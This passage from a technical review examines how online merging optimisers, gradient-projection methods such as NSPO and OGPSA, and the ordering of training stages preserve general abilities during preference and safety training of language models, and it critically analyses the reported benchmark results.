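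Each cell shows the benchmark average, then the MT-Bench score.

| Method | Qwen1.5-1.8B | Qwen1.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 41.8 / 4.37 | 57.3 / 6.97 | 57.7 / 7.97 |
| AdamW | 41.8 / 4.59 | 58.4 / 7.18 | 58.0 / 8.04 |
| AdamW with tuned β | 42.2 / 4.59 | 58.5 / 6.95 | 59.0 / 8.12 |
| Moving average of weights | 41.8 / 4.68 | 58.2 / 6.86 | 58.3 / 8.22 |
| ChildTuning (gradient dropout) | 42.1 / 4.62 | 58.3 / 7.07 | 58.2 / 8.18 |
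| LoRA | 41.7 / 4.52 | 58.6 / 7.04 | 58.6 / 8.11 |
| One merge, plain average | 42.0 / 4.56 | 58.2 / 6.90 | 56.8 / 8.15 |
| One merge, DARE | 42.0 / 4.68 | 58.6 / 7.05 | 58.5 / 8.18 |
| One merge, TIES | 41.7 / 4.49 | 59.0 / 6.97 | 58.0 / 8.05 |
| OnTIES | 42.1 / 4.74 | 58.9 / 7.10 | 58.0 / 8.20 |
| OnDARE | 42.3 / 4.83 | 59.5 / 7.30 | 59.3 / 8.23 |

OnDARE has the highest value in all six columns. Compared with AdamW, it gained 0.5, 1.1 and 1.3 points on the benchmark average and 0.24, 0.12 and 0.19 on MT-Bench, so it had a better trade-off than AdamW, even after a search over β for AdamW. OnTIES was less consistent. On the 7-billion-parameter model it lost a little on MT-Bench, and on Llama it left the benchmark average unchanged.

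The gains on MT-Bench are the more convincing of the two. Lu and colleagues estimate that the judge's inconsistent marking gives each score a standard deviation of about 0.05, which implies about 0.07 for the difference between two scores. The gains on the smallest model and on Llama are well outside that noise, but the 0.12 gain on the 7-billion-parameter model is less clear. The estimate also leaves out the change in score from training the same model again with a different random seed.

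On AlpacaEval, OnDARE's gains over AdamW are large relative to the standard deviation of about 0.5 only for Llama. The paper's figures for Llama are also inconsistent. The main results list a gain of 1.57 points for OnDARE and 0.84 for OnTIES, but the full scores in the appendix show the reverse.

The gain in the benchmark average comes mostly from one or two categories in each model. On Llama, 0.9 of the 1.3 points come from the code-switching test, where the share of answers in the right language rose from 41.4% to 48.0%. The test has 244 questions, so this is a difference of 16 answers. Most of the remaining gain comes from function calling, and the gains and losses across the other five categories nearly cancel. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, ten code-switching answers account for more than half of the gain.

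On the smallest model, the gain comes from reading comprehension, which rose by 4.9 points while the other six categories fell slightly on average. The scoring method may partly explain the rise. Lu and colleagues counted how many keywords from the correct answer appeared in the model's answer, with no penalty for extra words. This avoids lowering a model's score for writing full sentences, but a longer answer can also score higher without showing better understanding.

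Leaving out code-switching reduces OnDARE's average gain to about half a point on all three models. The gains are then more consistent than in the original figures, but half a point is a small difference when some of the benchmarks are small. The mathematics average, for example, includes one test of 101 problems and another of 250.

OnDARE also had the advantage of more settings to tune. Lu and colleagues tried six learning rates for AdamW. Their own optimisers also required choosing $p$ and $\alpha$, and they tried at least three values of each setting. They tuned the single merges widely too, trying three shares of entries to keep and five merging weights, so the comparison with those merges is fairer.

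### Whether there was a tax to remove

The main experiments showed little alignment tax for OnDARE to reduce. AdamW's benchmark average matched the reference model's on the smaller Qwen model, and was 1.1 points higher on the larger one and 0.3 points higher on Llama. OnDARE therefore mostly added to a small gain. That would be useful, but it isn't evidence that OnDARE can prevent the large losses seen in InstructGPT or OpenLLaMA.

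An average can hide losses, and AdamW did lower some categories:

| Category that fell with AdamW | Reference | AdamW | OnTIES | OnDARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B, reading | 52.2 | 50.8 | 50.3 | 55.7 |
| Qwen 1.8B, function calling | 70.8 | 67.5 | 69.0 | 65.8 |
| Qwen 7B, coding | 23.0 | 22.1 | 22.2 | 22.9 |
| Qwen 7B, code-switching | 75.0 | 71.7 | 73.0 | 75.8 |
| Llama 8B, coding | 39.5 | 39.3 | 38.6 | 38.0 |
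| Llama 8B, code-switching | 41.8 | 41.4 | 41.0 | 48.0 |

OnDARE fully or almost fully repaired four of these six losses and made the other two worse. OnTIES fully repaired none and made three worse. These results look more like scattered ups and downs than protection of existing abilities, which should be most reliable where training had damaged them.

Lu and colleagues also tried the optimisers on the 7-billion-parameter model with two other losses, IPO and KTO. KTO learns from individual answers labelled good or bad rather than from pairs. The reference model scored 57.3 on the benchmark average and 6.97 on MT-Bench.

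| Loss | AdamW | OnDARE | OnTIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.4 / 7.18 | 59.5 / 7.30 | 58.9 / 7.10 |
| IPO | 58.1 / 7.06 | 57.0 / 7.09 | 57.3 / 7.34 |
| KTO | 58.3 / 7.18 | 58.6 / 7.46 | 59.3 / 7.42 |

Compared with AdamW, both merging optimisers improved both scores with KTO but lowered the benchmark average with IPO. In the IPO runs, only OnDARE, which was intended to reduce the alignment tax, caused one, taking the average 0.3 points below the reference model's. That drop is small and may be noise, but gains of a similar size with DPO may be noise too.

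### How much the SFT term can contribute

If merging explains the gains, the SFT term ought to move the weights by a meaningful amount. The simplest way to check is to add up its contributions. Each step adds $\alpha\tau$ to the weights that $F$ keeps, so over $T$ steps OnDARE adds on average

$$T\,\alpha\,p\,\tau$$

In *Online Merging Optimizers*, Lu, Yu and colleagues give a batch size of 128 for all their main and follow-up runs. An example script in their code repository makes two passes through UltraFeedback, which would take about 950 steps at that batch size. The script sets $\alpha = 10^{-7}$ and $p = 0.01$, which would add about one millionth of the SFT delta over the whole run. The main runs may have used other values, but even with every entry kept, $\alpha = 10^{-7}$ would add only about one ten-thousandth of it.

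Some of these additions may be too small to change the stored weight. For example, for a weight of 0.02 that SFT changed by 0.001, the SFT term adds $10^{-10}$ at $\alpha = 10^{-7}$, but 32-bit numbers near 0.02 are about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ apart. If OnDARE keeps the SFT entry and drops AdamW's, the weight stays the same.

The sign rule in OnTIES would rarely matter either. AdamW usually changes a weight by up to roughly the learning rate, which is $10^{-6}$ in the script. That is about 10,000 times as large as the SFT term in this example, so AdamW's change nearly always determines the sign when the two have opposite signs.

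Lu and colleagues tested different values of $\alpha$ with OnDARE on the smallest model. The last column gives an upper limit, calculated by assuming 950 steps with every entry kept.

| $\alpha$ | Benchmark average | MT-Bench | Most of the SFT delta it could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-4}$ | 7.4 | 1.00 | 9.5% |
| $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 37.2 | 3.13 | 4.8% |
| $10^{-5}$ | 40.1 | 4.37 | 0.95% |
| $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 41.8 | 4.66 | 0.48% |
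| $10^{-6}$ | 41.6 | 4.76 | 0.095% |
| $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 40.1 | 4.79 | 0.048% |
| $10^{-7}$ | 39.2 | 4.85 | 0.0095% |

Their discussion of these results reverses the effect of $\alpha$. They define a larger $\alpha$ as stronger regularisation, but then write that MT-Bench rises with $\alpha$ because there is less regularisation. In the reported scores, MT-Bench rises as $\alpha$ falls, which agrees with their definition. They also place the peak of the benchmark average at $5 \times 10^{-7}$, but the highest score in the table is at $5 \times 10^{-6}$.

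With the direction corrected, $\alpha$ seems to act much like β. Lowering $\alpha$ from $5 \times 10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ raised MT-Bench by 0.19 and lowered benchmark scores by 2.6 points. This is the best evidence that the SFT term protects general ability. It also suggests a trade-off, since none of these settings matches the 42.3 and 4.83 in OnDARE's main results. The main run must have differed in $p$, the learning rate or some other setting, and such differences evidently affect the scores by as much as the gain Lu and colleagues report over AdamW.

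But the table is hard to reconcile with the published formula. At $\alpha = 10^{-4}$, the model got the lowest possible score on MT-Bench. Over 950 steps, the formula would extend the SFT delta by at most 9.5% at that setting, which shouldn't destroy a model. It's also unclear how adding less than half a percent could protect one. The runs may have been much longer than 950 steps. The example script uses a batch size of 8, which would mean about 15,000 steps and could add up to one and a half times the SFT delta at $\alpha = 10^{-4}$, enough to break a model. Or the code may do something that the formula leaves out. Until someone settles this, the results are better evidence about the software than about the merging rule in the paper.

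### Smaller steps as a rival explanation

If the SFT term contributes almost nothing, OnDARE reduces to AdamW with most of each update removed. At $p = 0.01$ and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, its average step is the same as AdamW's at a learning rate of $10^{-8}$. The lowest learning rate tried for AdamW was $10^{-7}$, so the baselines may never have included steps this small. A lower learning rate greatly reduced forgetting in the distillation experiments by Piskorz and colleagues, and it could do the same here.

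Small steps would explain why a model keeps its old abilities, but they make the higher MT-Bench scores harder to explain. To a first approximation, an update with 99% of its entries dropped at random lowers the loss only 1% as much as the full update. At the script's settings, 950 steps of OnDARE would then make about as much progress as ten steps of AdamW, which are unlikely to raise a model's MT-Bench score from 6.97 to 7.30. The main runs therefore probably used a larger $p$ or a higher learning rate. If so, their steps were larger than the script's settings imply, though still smaller than AdamW's at the same learning rate.

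Lu and colleagues tested values of $p$ from 1 down to $10^{-5}$ on the smallest model and report that training remained robust down to $5 \times 10^{-4}$, where the optimiser discards 99.95% of each update. OnTIES was more sensitive than OnDARE at the lowest values, which they attribute to OnTIES always favouring the largest entries. The reference model already scored 4.37 on MT-Bench, and their chart of the scores runs from 1 to 5, so a model that had barely changed would also look robust. The result therefore does not show that nearly all of each update is redundant.

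Their ChildTuning baseline shows the effect of dropping updates without an SFT term. It discards random entries of the gradient, at the same drop rates as their own optimisers. OnDARE beat it by 0.2, 1.2 and 1.1 points on the benchmark average and by 0.21, 0.23 and 0.05 on MT-Bench. They describe OnDARE with $\alpha = 0$ as equivalent to ChildTuning, so the difference would be the effect of the SFT term.

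The two aren't equivalent under AdamW, because ChildTuning drops entries before AdamW processes the gradient, while OnDARE drops them afterwards. Suppose a gradient entry is always $g$ and ChildTuning keeps it 1% of the time. AdamW's running average of the gradient is then about $0.01g$, and its running average of the squared gradient is about $0.01g^2$. AdamW divides the first by the square root of the second, which is about $0.1g$, so the average step is about 10% of its normal size. With OnDARE, the average step is 1% of its normal size. At the same drop rate and learning rate, ChildTuning therefore moves the weights about ten times as far, so comparing it with OnDARE can't separate the effect of the SFT term from that of step size. Running OnDARE with $\alpha = 0$ would isolate the effect of the SFT term.

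Lu and colleagues also varied how often the optimisers merge. In the step-K version, AdamW takes $K$ ordinary steps, then the optimiser returns to the weights from the previous merge and applies $F$ to the total change since then. They tried $K$ from 5 to 200 on the smallest model. As merging became less frequent, MT-Bench scores fell towards AdamW's, while the benchmark average fell less. They conclude that frequent merging matters more for reward than for preventing forgetting. This is somewhat at odds with the purpose of merging, which is to preserve the SFT model's abilities.

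$K$ also affects how many weights receive merged changes. At $p = 0.01$, OnDARE with $K = 1$ gives nearly every weight a chance to change during 950 steps, while the four merges at $K = 200$ change only about 4% of weights. If training ends between merges, the changes made since the last merge also stay at full size. With 950 steps and $K = 200$, the changes from the final 150 steps could easily outweigh all the heavily reduced changes before them. The model would then behave like one briefly trained with AdamW, which may be why its scores approached AdamW's.

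### Pursuing reward with a smaller β

The most direct way to test whether researchers can pursue reward more boldly is to lower β. Lu and colleagues compared AdamW with OnTIES on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model at values of β down to 0.001. The two performed about equally at β = 0.1, but OnTIES kept a clearly higher benchmark average at lower values. At β = 0.001, its MT-Bench score was still above 6.9, while AdamW's had fallen to 6.25.

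AdamW was plainly overoptimising at that point, since its answers scored below the reference model's 6.97 and its benchmark scores were also worse. OnTIES prevented most of this damage, but the extra freedom didn't improve its answers. Its score of about 6.9 was roughly what the model had before preference training, and lower than the 7.10 OnTIES scored at β = 0.1. The experiment therefore shows that OnTIES reduces the harm from setting β too low, but gives no reason to choose such a low β.

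Smaller steps could also produce this result. The DPO gradient for each pair is proportional to $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m_\theta)$, where $m_\theta$ is how far the policy has moved towards the preferred answer. AdamW largely cancels the first β because it rescales the gradient. The second β determines when a pair stops having much effect on training. At β = 0.1, a pair's weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.05 once $m_\theta$ reaches 30. At β = 0.001, the same fall requires an $m_\theta$ of 3,000, so the weight stays nearly constant and the learning rate and number of steps largely decide how far the policy moves. An optimiser that discards much of each update would move the policy less and so do less harm.

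The obvious comparison is therefore AdamW with a lower learning rate. Lu and colleagues say they searched six learning rates for all their AdamW experiments, which should include this one. But at the lowest rate, $10^{-7}$, AdamW would probably have stayed close to the reference model's score instead of falling to 6.25. They probably either didn't choose the learning rate again for each β or chose it by some other measure. If a slower AdamW run matched OnTIES at β = 0.001, the advantage of OnTIES would come from step size. If OnTIES still did better, this would be strong evidence for the merging rule.

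### Later use and replication

Alibaba's 2024 technical reports on Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 list the online merging optimiser as part of those models' preference training. The team evidently thought it worth the extra memory. But the team also invented the optimiser, so its use in these models isn't an independent test, and the released models can't show how the same training would have turned out with AdamW.

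Independent replications are hard to find. Lu and colleagues released their code and say that it can train models with 70 billion parameters or more, although their published comparisons stop at 8 billion. Each training run took about three hours on 64 data-centre GPUs, so a well-funded laboratory could repeat the central comparison with several random seeds, but most others would find it expensive.

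Research on preference losses shows why such a replication would be useful. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) compares DPO with many of its variants under equal conditions and concludes that earlier claims for a best method often depended on set-up details that researchers had not explored. The paper compares losses rather than optimisers, but OnDARE's lead over AdamW is similarly modest and may also depend on such a detail, namely the size of OnDARE's steps.

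## Projecting updates away from existing abilities

The online merging optimisers may have preserved general ability mainly by taking smaller steps. Gradient projection changes the direction of each step instead, removing the part that would affect abilities the developer wants to keep. Researchers have tested it mostly in safety training, where it preserved general benchmark scores well and usually reduced safety only slightly or not at all. Training for helpfulness is a harder case because it is meant to change the model's answers to ordinary requests.

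### What projection keeps and gives up

Suppose the gradient of the new loss is $g = (3, 4)$, and moving the weights in the direction $u = (1, 0)$ would change an old ability. Projection subtracts the part of the gradient that lies along $u$:

$$\tilde g = g - (g \cdot u)\,u = (3,4) - 3\,(1,0) = (0,4)$$

The second weight moves as before and the first stays fixed, so a small step leaves the old ability unchanged. Progress on the new task is slower, because a step of size $\eta$ lowers the new loss by about $16\eta$ with projection, compared with about $25\eta$ along the full gradient. More steps can often make up the difference, but not if the new task can improve only by moving the first weight.

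Projection also removes changes that would have helped. If the gradient of the old loss is $(-1, 0)$, it conflicts with the new gradient, and the full step would raise the old loss by $3\eta$. If it is $(1, 0)$, the two gradients agree, and the full step would lower the old loss by $3\eta$. The projected gradient is $(0, 4)$ in both cases. A developer could project only when the gradients conflict, but the two main methods for language models always project.

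### Protecting internal representations

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, protect the outputs of the model's layers on a sample of general data. Most of a language model's weights sit in linear layers, which multiply an input vector by a weight matrix $W$. Before training, NSPO runs 1,000 examples of common sense, mathematics and code through the model and collects each layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix $K$. If a weight change $\Delta$ satisfies $\Delta K = 0$, then

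$$(W + \Delta)K = WK$$

and the layer gives the same outputs on those examples as before.

$K$ has a column for every token, so NSPO works with the much smaller matrix $KK^\top$, which has the same null space. A singular value decomposition, $KK^\top = U \Lambda U^\top$, splits the input space into perpendicular directions. The eigenvalue of each direction is the sum, over all tokens, of the squared component of the input in that direction, so it measures how much the general data uses it. NSPO keeps the directions with eigenvalues below $5 \times 10^{-4}$ as the columns of $\hat U$ and multiplies each layer's policy gradient $G$ by the projection onto them:

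$$\tilde G = G\, \hat U \hat U^\top$$

Suppose every general input to a layer is a multiple of $(1, 0)$. The unused direction is then $(0, 1)$, and projecting a gradient row of $(3, 4)$ onto it gives $(0, 4)$. An update along this row doesn't change the layer's output for a general input such as $(2, 0)$, but it changes the output for a harmful request whose input is $(2, 1)$. If a harmful request also produced the input $(2, 0)$, training couldn't change the layer's output for it.

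The rest of the method is GRPO without its KL penalty, which Niu and colleagues removed because it pulls the policy back towards a less safe reference model. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 11,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. The reward came from Llama Guard 4, a classifier that labels answers as safe or unsafe. The table shows their average scores on seven safety tests, where lower is better, and on seven general benchmarks. W-DOOR trains on refusals while unlearning harmful answers, and MoCAN and BFPO balance safety against helpfulness.

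| Method | Llama, harmful answers (%) | Llama, general score | Qwen, harmful answers (%) | Qwen, general score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.7 | 43.6 | 10.7 | 58.9 |
| DPO on safety labels | 4.3 | 38.9 | 11.3 | 58.5 |
| W-DOOR | 6.3 | 40.8 | 3.8 | 42.5 |
| MoCAN | 8.1 | 43.3 | 11.2 | 59.3 |
| BFPO | 6.7 | 44.2 | 8.0 | 59.1 |
| NSPO | 3.1 | 43.0 | 3.2 | 59.1 |

NSPO gave the fewest harmful answers on both models and stayed within 0.6 points of the original general score. BFPO did better on general ability with Llama but gave about twice as many harmful answers. NSPO's largest general loss was on AlpacaEval, where Llama's win rate fell from 96.2% to 93.2%, slightly more than the 2.67-point maximum that Niu and colleagues state. AlpacaEval is the only one of the seven benchmarks that scores open-ended answers, so it is the closest to a test of helpfulness.

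NSPO's advantage may not come entirely from projection. NSPO trained models on their own answers, which reduces forgetting in many experiments, while the DPO baselines learned from fixed pairs. Those baselines also used a $\beta$ of 0.001, low enough to cause overoptimisation in the online merging experiments. The fairest comparison is with GRPO. Without a KL penalty, GRPO made the models safe but they lost a good deal of general ability. With the penalty, they kept the ability but lost much of the safety. NSPO did well on both safety and general ability, but Niu and colleagues tested only one penalty strength for GRPO, which they give as 0.1 in the text and 0.001 in their list of settings. Testing a range of $\beta$ values would show whether NSPO beats penalised GRPO at every penalty strength or only at a badly chosen one.

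The choice of what to protect made little difference on Qwen. Raising the eigenvalue cut-off a hundredfold, from 0.0005 to 0.05, changed the general average by only 0.2 points. A projection built from code alone gave a GSM8K score of 83.2%, compared with 82.9% for one built from mathematics. This could mean that the method is robust, or only that there was little loss to prevent, since safety training with DPO lowered Qwen's score by just 0.4 points. Repeating these tests on Llama, which lost 4.7 points under DPO, would be more informative.

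NSPO adds little to training time or memory use. On Llama, a training step took 84.8 seconds, compared with 81.2 for GRPO without a penalty and 108.5 for GRPO with one, which also has to run the reference model. Peak GPU memory rose by about 3 gigabytes, to 72. On Qwen, NSPO was 8% slower than unpenalised GRPO and used a similar amount of extra memory. Niu and colleagues limit the extra GPU memory by storing the projection matrices in ordinary memory and loading one layer's at a time.

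### Protecting the loss on reference data

In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun and colleagues protect a few losses instead of a large set of representations. Their method, OGPSA, computes the model's loss $L_i$ and its gradient $g_i$ on each of several small reference datasets. A weight change $\Delta\theta$ leaves all these losses unchanged to first order if $g_i \cdot \Delta\theta = 0$ for every $i$.

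They used 200 examples from UltraFeedback to represent helpfulness and 200 from HaluEval, which pairs correct answers with invented ones, to represent truthfulness. This gives two reference gradients. The Gram-Schmidt procedure scales the first to length one to get $u_1$, subtracts from the second its part along $u_1$, and scales the remainder to get $u_2$. (If almost nothing remains, it drops the second gradient as redundant.) Each safety gradient then becomes

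$$\tilde g = g - (g \cdot u_1)\,u_1 - (g \cdot u_2)\,u_2$$

OGPSA's projected update lowers the safety loss faster than any other direction that satisfies the constraints. OGPSA recomputes the reference gradients every 30 steps in SFT and every 5 steps in DPO, because they change as the model does.

NSPO's condition implies OGPSA's for any loss on the same data. In a linear layer, the gradient of any loss on an input $k$ has the form $\delta k^\top$, where $\delta$ is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. Its dot product with a weight change $\Delta$ is $\delta^\top \Delta k$, which is zero whenever $\Delta k = 0$. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) uses this fact to protect earlier rounds of unlearning without storing their gradients. NSPO's condition is much stricter than OGPSA's, however. OGPSA removes only two directions from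 a space with about eight billion dimensions, and individual answers can change as long as the two reference losses stay the same.

Sun and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. In SFT, the models learned to reproduce refusals written by GPT-4o-mini. In DPO, the refusal was the preferred answer and the most unsafe answer in the dataset was the rejected one. Each cell shows the average score on four safety tests, then the average on six general benchmarks. Higher is better for both.

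| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7 / 49.3 | 55.8 / 56.9 |
| SFT | 79.8 / 47.0 | 85.4 / 53.7 |
| SFT with projection | 80.1 / 48.7 | 83.1 / 55.7 |
| DPO | 72.9 / 40.4 | 72.6 / 55.3 |
| DPO with projection | 73.8 / 49.2 | 78.9 / 56.5 |
| SFT then DPO | 79.7 / 43.1 | 88.4 / 51.8 |
| SFT then DPO, merged with the original | 72.7 / 48.2 | 77.6 / 54.5 |
| SFT then DPO, with 10,000 general examples | 69.2 / 48.0 | 73.7 / 54.1 |
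| SFT then DPO, with projection | 80.0 / 47.9 | 87.8 / 55.0 |

In the full SFT-then-DPO recipe, projection recovered 78% of the lost general ability on Llama and 63% on Qwen, with almost no change in safety. Merging and replay recovered similar amounts but lowered safety by 7 to 15 points. Sun and colleagues tested only one setting of each, so better-tuned versions might come closer to projection's results.

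These plain averages are a better guide than the paper's headline "average gain", which rises from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama with projection. That figure averages relative changes, so it gives enormous weight to SimpleQA, a hard test of short factual questions. Llama scored 0.28% on SimpleQA without projection and 3.28% with it, and those three points account for more than the whole difference in average gain.

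Some abilities still suffered. Llama's score on the instruction-following test IFEval fell from 67.3% to 43.3% with plain SFT and DPO, and still fell to 57.7% with projection. On Qwen, MMLU was 1.5 points lower with projection than without it.

Removing only two directions out of billions has a surprisingly large effect, since two random directions in a space that large would have almost no overlap with the safety gradient. A likely explanation is that the safety data contains only refusals, so the model learns to refuse more questions of every kind, which would raise the loss on ordinary questions. The SimpleQA results fit this explanation. SFT lowered Qwen's score from 3.3% to 0.8%, while its score on MMLU, where the model only has to choose an option, fell by 1.5 points. When Sun and colleagues replaced both reference sets with 200 school maths problems, the SimpleQA score recovered to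 3.4%. Maths problems contain no trivia, so projection probably preserved the habit of answering rather than particular facts. Measuring how much the gradients conflict would test this explanation, but Sun and colleagues leave that to future work.

OGPSA is slower than NSPO. SFT took 1 hour 49 minutes without projection, 2 hours 56 minutes with it and 4 hours 5 minutes with replayed general data. OGPSA also stores two directions, each as large as the SFT delta in online merging. For an 8-billion-parameter model, they take about 32 gigabytes, which a developer can split across several GPUs.

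### Where the guarantees stop

OGPSA's guarantee holds for one very small step. Suppose the old loss is $a + b^2$ and the weights $a$ and $b$ both start at zero. The gradient of the old loss, which is the protected direction, is $(1, 0)$, so projection turns a new gradient of $(3, 4)$ into $(0, 4)$. One step with a learning rate of $\eta = 0.1$ moves $b$ to −0.4 and raises the old loss by 0.16, the curvature term that a first-order guarantee ignores. If the new gradient stays the same and the protected direction is never updated, ten steps move $b$ to −4 and raise the old loss by 16. Recomputing the protected direction before every step keeps the total rise to about 0.5.

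When Sun and colleagues computed Qwen's reference gradients only once, at the start of DPO, SimpleQA ended at 1.5%, about the same as without projection. Recomputing them every ten steps gave 2.9%, and every five steps gave 3.4%. The run had only about 78 steps, so the initial directions went out of date very quickly. Recomputing more often didn't help every ability, though. IFEval fell from 63.4% when the gradients were recomputed every five steps to 59.9% when they were recomputed every two.

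NSPO's guarantee would be stronger if the null space were exact. The first layer would give the same outputs on the general examples, so the next layer would receive the same inputs, and so on to the final answer, however many steps training took. This assumes plain gradient descent and no changes outside the projected layers. But 1,000 examples contain far more tokens than Llama's 4,096 internal dimensions, so there are probably few directions that no token uses at all. That is why NSPO needs a cut-off, and the directions just below it still carry a little of the general data. If $\Delta$ is the total weight change and lies within the kept directions, then

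$$\|\Delta K\|_F \le \sqrt{5 \times 10^{-4}}\; \|\Delta\|_F \approx 0.022\, \|\Delta\|_F$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The possible change in the layer's outputs grows in proportion to the weight change. As outputs shift, later layers also receive inputs that differ from those in $K$, which NSPO records only once.

As with replay, neither guarantee extends to abilities that the sample barely covers, such as French in NSPO's 1,000 examples. The benchmarks in these papers are also a fairly easy test, since they mostly cover the same fields as the protected data.

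The optimiser can also undo part of the projection. Suppose the protected direction is $(1, 2)$. Projecting $(3, 4)$ gives $(0.8, -0.4)$, which is perpendicular to it. On its first step, Adam divides each entry by its own size, giving $(1, -1)$, which is no longer perpendicular. This update moves a third as far along the protected direction as Adam's update would have without projection, and with the opposite sign. *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (2023) reports catastrophic forgetting from this effect when agents learned a series of games, and fixes it by projecting Adam's output instead of its input. *Hyperbolic Multimodal Continual Learning* (2026) projects before AdamW and explicitly disclaims exact preservation for this reason.

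Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning*, describe a related problem with projections that remove only part of a gradient. If projection halves the gradient in a protected direction, Adam's running estimate of the gradient's size also halves. Adam divides by that estimate, so the step returns to roughly its original size. They trained a 256-million-parameter language model on eight subject areas in turn and measured forgetting, where lower scores are better. When the areas overlapped heavily, the model scored 13.2 without protection, 12.5 to 12.8 with standard projection methods, and 11.6 when 0.5% of the old data was replayed. Their own method scored 9.4. It bases Adam's size estimate on the unprojected gradient and projects less when the new gradient overlaps more with the old ones. With a fixed projection strength,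 the same change to Adam made forgetting worse (14.1) than no protection.

NSPO and OGPSA remove the whole component and so leave no remainder for Adam to amplify, but Adam's rescaling can still affect both methods, as in the $(1, 2)$ example. Their proofs assume plain gradient steps. The good benchmark results suggest that this effect did little harm in short runs, but it could matter more in a long one.

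### From refusals to helpfulness

Projection suits safety training unusually well because a harmful request often differs from an ordinary one in ways the model already represents, so training can change how the model answers it without changing much else. Helpfulness training, however, is meant to improve answers to the same ordinary questions about maths, code and daily life that a developer would choose as general data. With an exact null space, NSPO would prevent any change to the model's answers on those examples, including improvements. Similarly, if a developer using OGPSA trained on UltraFeedback and also used it as reference data, the two gradients would nearly coincide and projection would remove most of the update. The developer would need reference data that captures abilities such as translation without also preserving the style of answer that the reward is meant to change.

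The rewards also differ. Once Llama Guard labels almost every answer safe, there is little left to gain, and Niu and colleagues found that training on all of their safety data worked no better than training on 40% of it. A learned helpfulness reward has no such limit, so small errors in the projection have more time to accumulate. Projection also doesn't address overoptimisation, and NSPO has no KL penalty to slow it.

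Tests of projection with a helpfulness reward are hard to find. *GCPO* (2026) applies a version to reinforcement learning on mathematics, steering updates away from the main directions of the model's weight matrices. The 9-billion-parameter GLM4 scored 74.6% on MATH500 when GCPO protected both the input and output sides of each matrix, and 73.6%, about five problems fewer, when it protected only the input side, as NSPO does. *Muon-OGD* (2026) adapts projection to Muon, a newer optimiser, for language models that learn tasks in sequence. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang et al., 2026) reverses the usual aim and protects safety while a model trains on school mathematics. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, its method reduced the average harmful score to 3.6%, compared with 14.4% for the best earlier method, and mathematics accuracy was 2 points higher.

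Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test in *OrthAlign*. They trained models on safety preferences first, then on helpfulness preferences from UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2. They decomposed the weight change from safety training and restricted helpfulness training to directions that had contributed little to it. To decide how many directions helpfulness training could use, they enlarged the weakest ones and measured how much the safety reward changed, a more direct test than an eigenvalue cut-off. Adding the method to existing alignment techniques improved harmlessness by an average of 25% and helpfulness by 5%.

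This is encouraging because projection left room for helpfulness to improve. However, *OrthAlign* protects an earlier preference rather than general ability, and its main scores cover harmlessness, helpfulness and truthfulness. A model could score well on all three and still have become worse at translation or coding.

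## Ordering the training stages and restoring lost abilities by distillation

Researchers have mostly tested projection, replay and weight averaging on one or two stages of training, but preparing a model for release takes many more. Each stage has its own reward, and any of them can damage abilities the model learned earlier. Some developers now order the stages to limit this damage and, partway through, train the model to imitate its own earlier checkpoints. The published scores suggest that this works well for the abilities developers track, but they provide much less evidence about other abilities.

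### Choosing the order

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, describe the training of an NVIDIA model in unusual detail. The model has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for any one token. After SFT, it goes through seven stages:

| Stage | Source of the training signal | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Instruction following | A program checks rules such as "under 200 words" | About 180 |
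| 2. Mixed tasks | Multiple-choice science, tool use and structured output | About 70 |
| 3. Distillation | Earlier checkpoints score each token | 40 to 50 |
| 4. Human preferences | A judge model compares pairs of answers | About 30 |
| 5. Long documents | A judge model marks answers to questions | About 30 |
| 6. Competitive programming | Test cases | Not stated |
| 7. Software engineering | A judge model, then test cases | 40 to 50 for the first part |

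Training on instruction following comes first because it can lower scores on ArenaHard, a test in which a judge model grades answers to users' requests. Preference training can then recover those scores, and it hardly affects instruction following. Starting with instructions also produces a checkpoint that can later be used as a teacher.

The order wouldn't matter if each stage added or subtracted a fixed number of points. But suppose instruction training lowers conversation quality by 5 points, and preference training raises it to about 85 whatever the starting score. A model that begins at 70 and trains on instructions first goes to 65 and then to 85. In the other order, it goes to 85 and then drops to 80.

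Yang and colleagues don't think one order of training stages is best for every model. They changed the order they had used for the first Nemotron-Cascade because better SFT data and harder reinforcement learning tasks had changed how the model behaved. Their reasoning is plausible, but they don't publish scores for the same model trained in a different order, so it's hard to know how much the order affected the results.

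They are also slightly inconsistent about preference training. When they explain the order of the stages, they call its effect on instruction following negligible, but they later say that preference training and instruction following can partly trade off. The scores support the first description. On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, the model scored 83.1% after the first stage and 82.9% at the end of training.

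Keeping that loss small depended on training the preference stage only with written-out reasoning. Training the model to answer both with and without reasoning gave slightly better preference scores, but it damaged instruction following so much that later training couldn't fully repair it. The preference stage also included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.03 to protect other abilities, although the reinforcement learning generally had no such penalty. This fits the case for keeping a penalty when the reward is a learned judgement, but the long-document stage also relies on a judge model and has no penalty.

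Some tasks, such as science questions, tool use and structured output, can share a stage. They didn't interfere with one another, and training on them together was efficient because their answers took similar amounts of time to generate and check. Long documents had a separate stage because mixing in other tasks lowered scores on unrelated benchmarks. Yang and colleagues stopped that stage after about 30 updates, when the model's answers began to lengthen rapidly.

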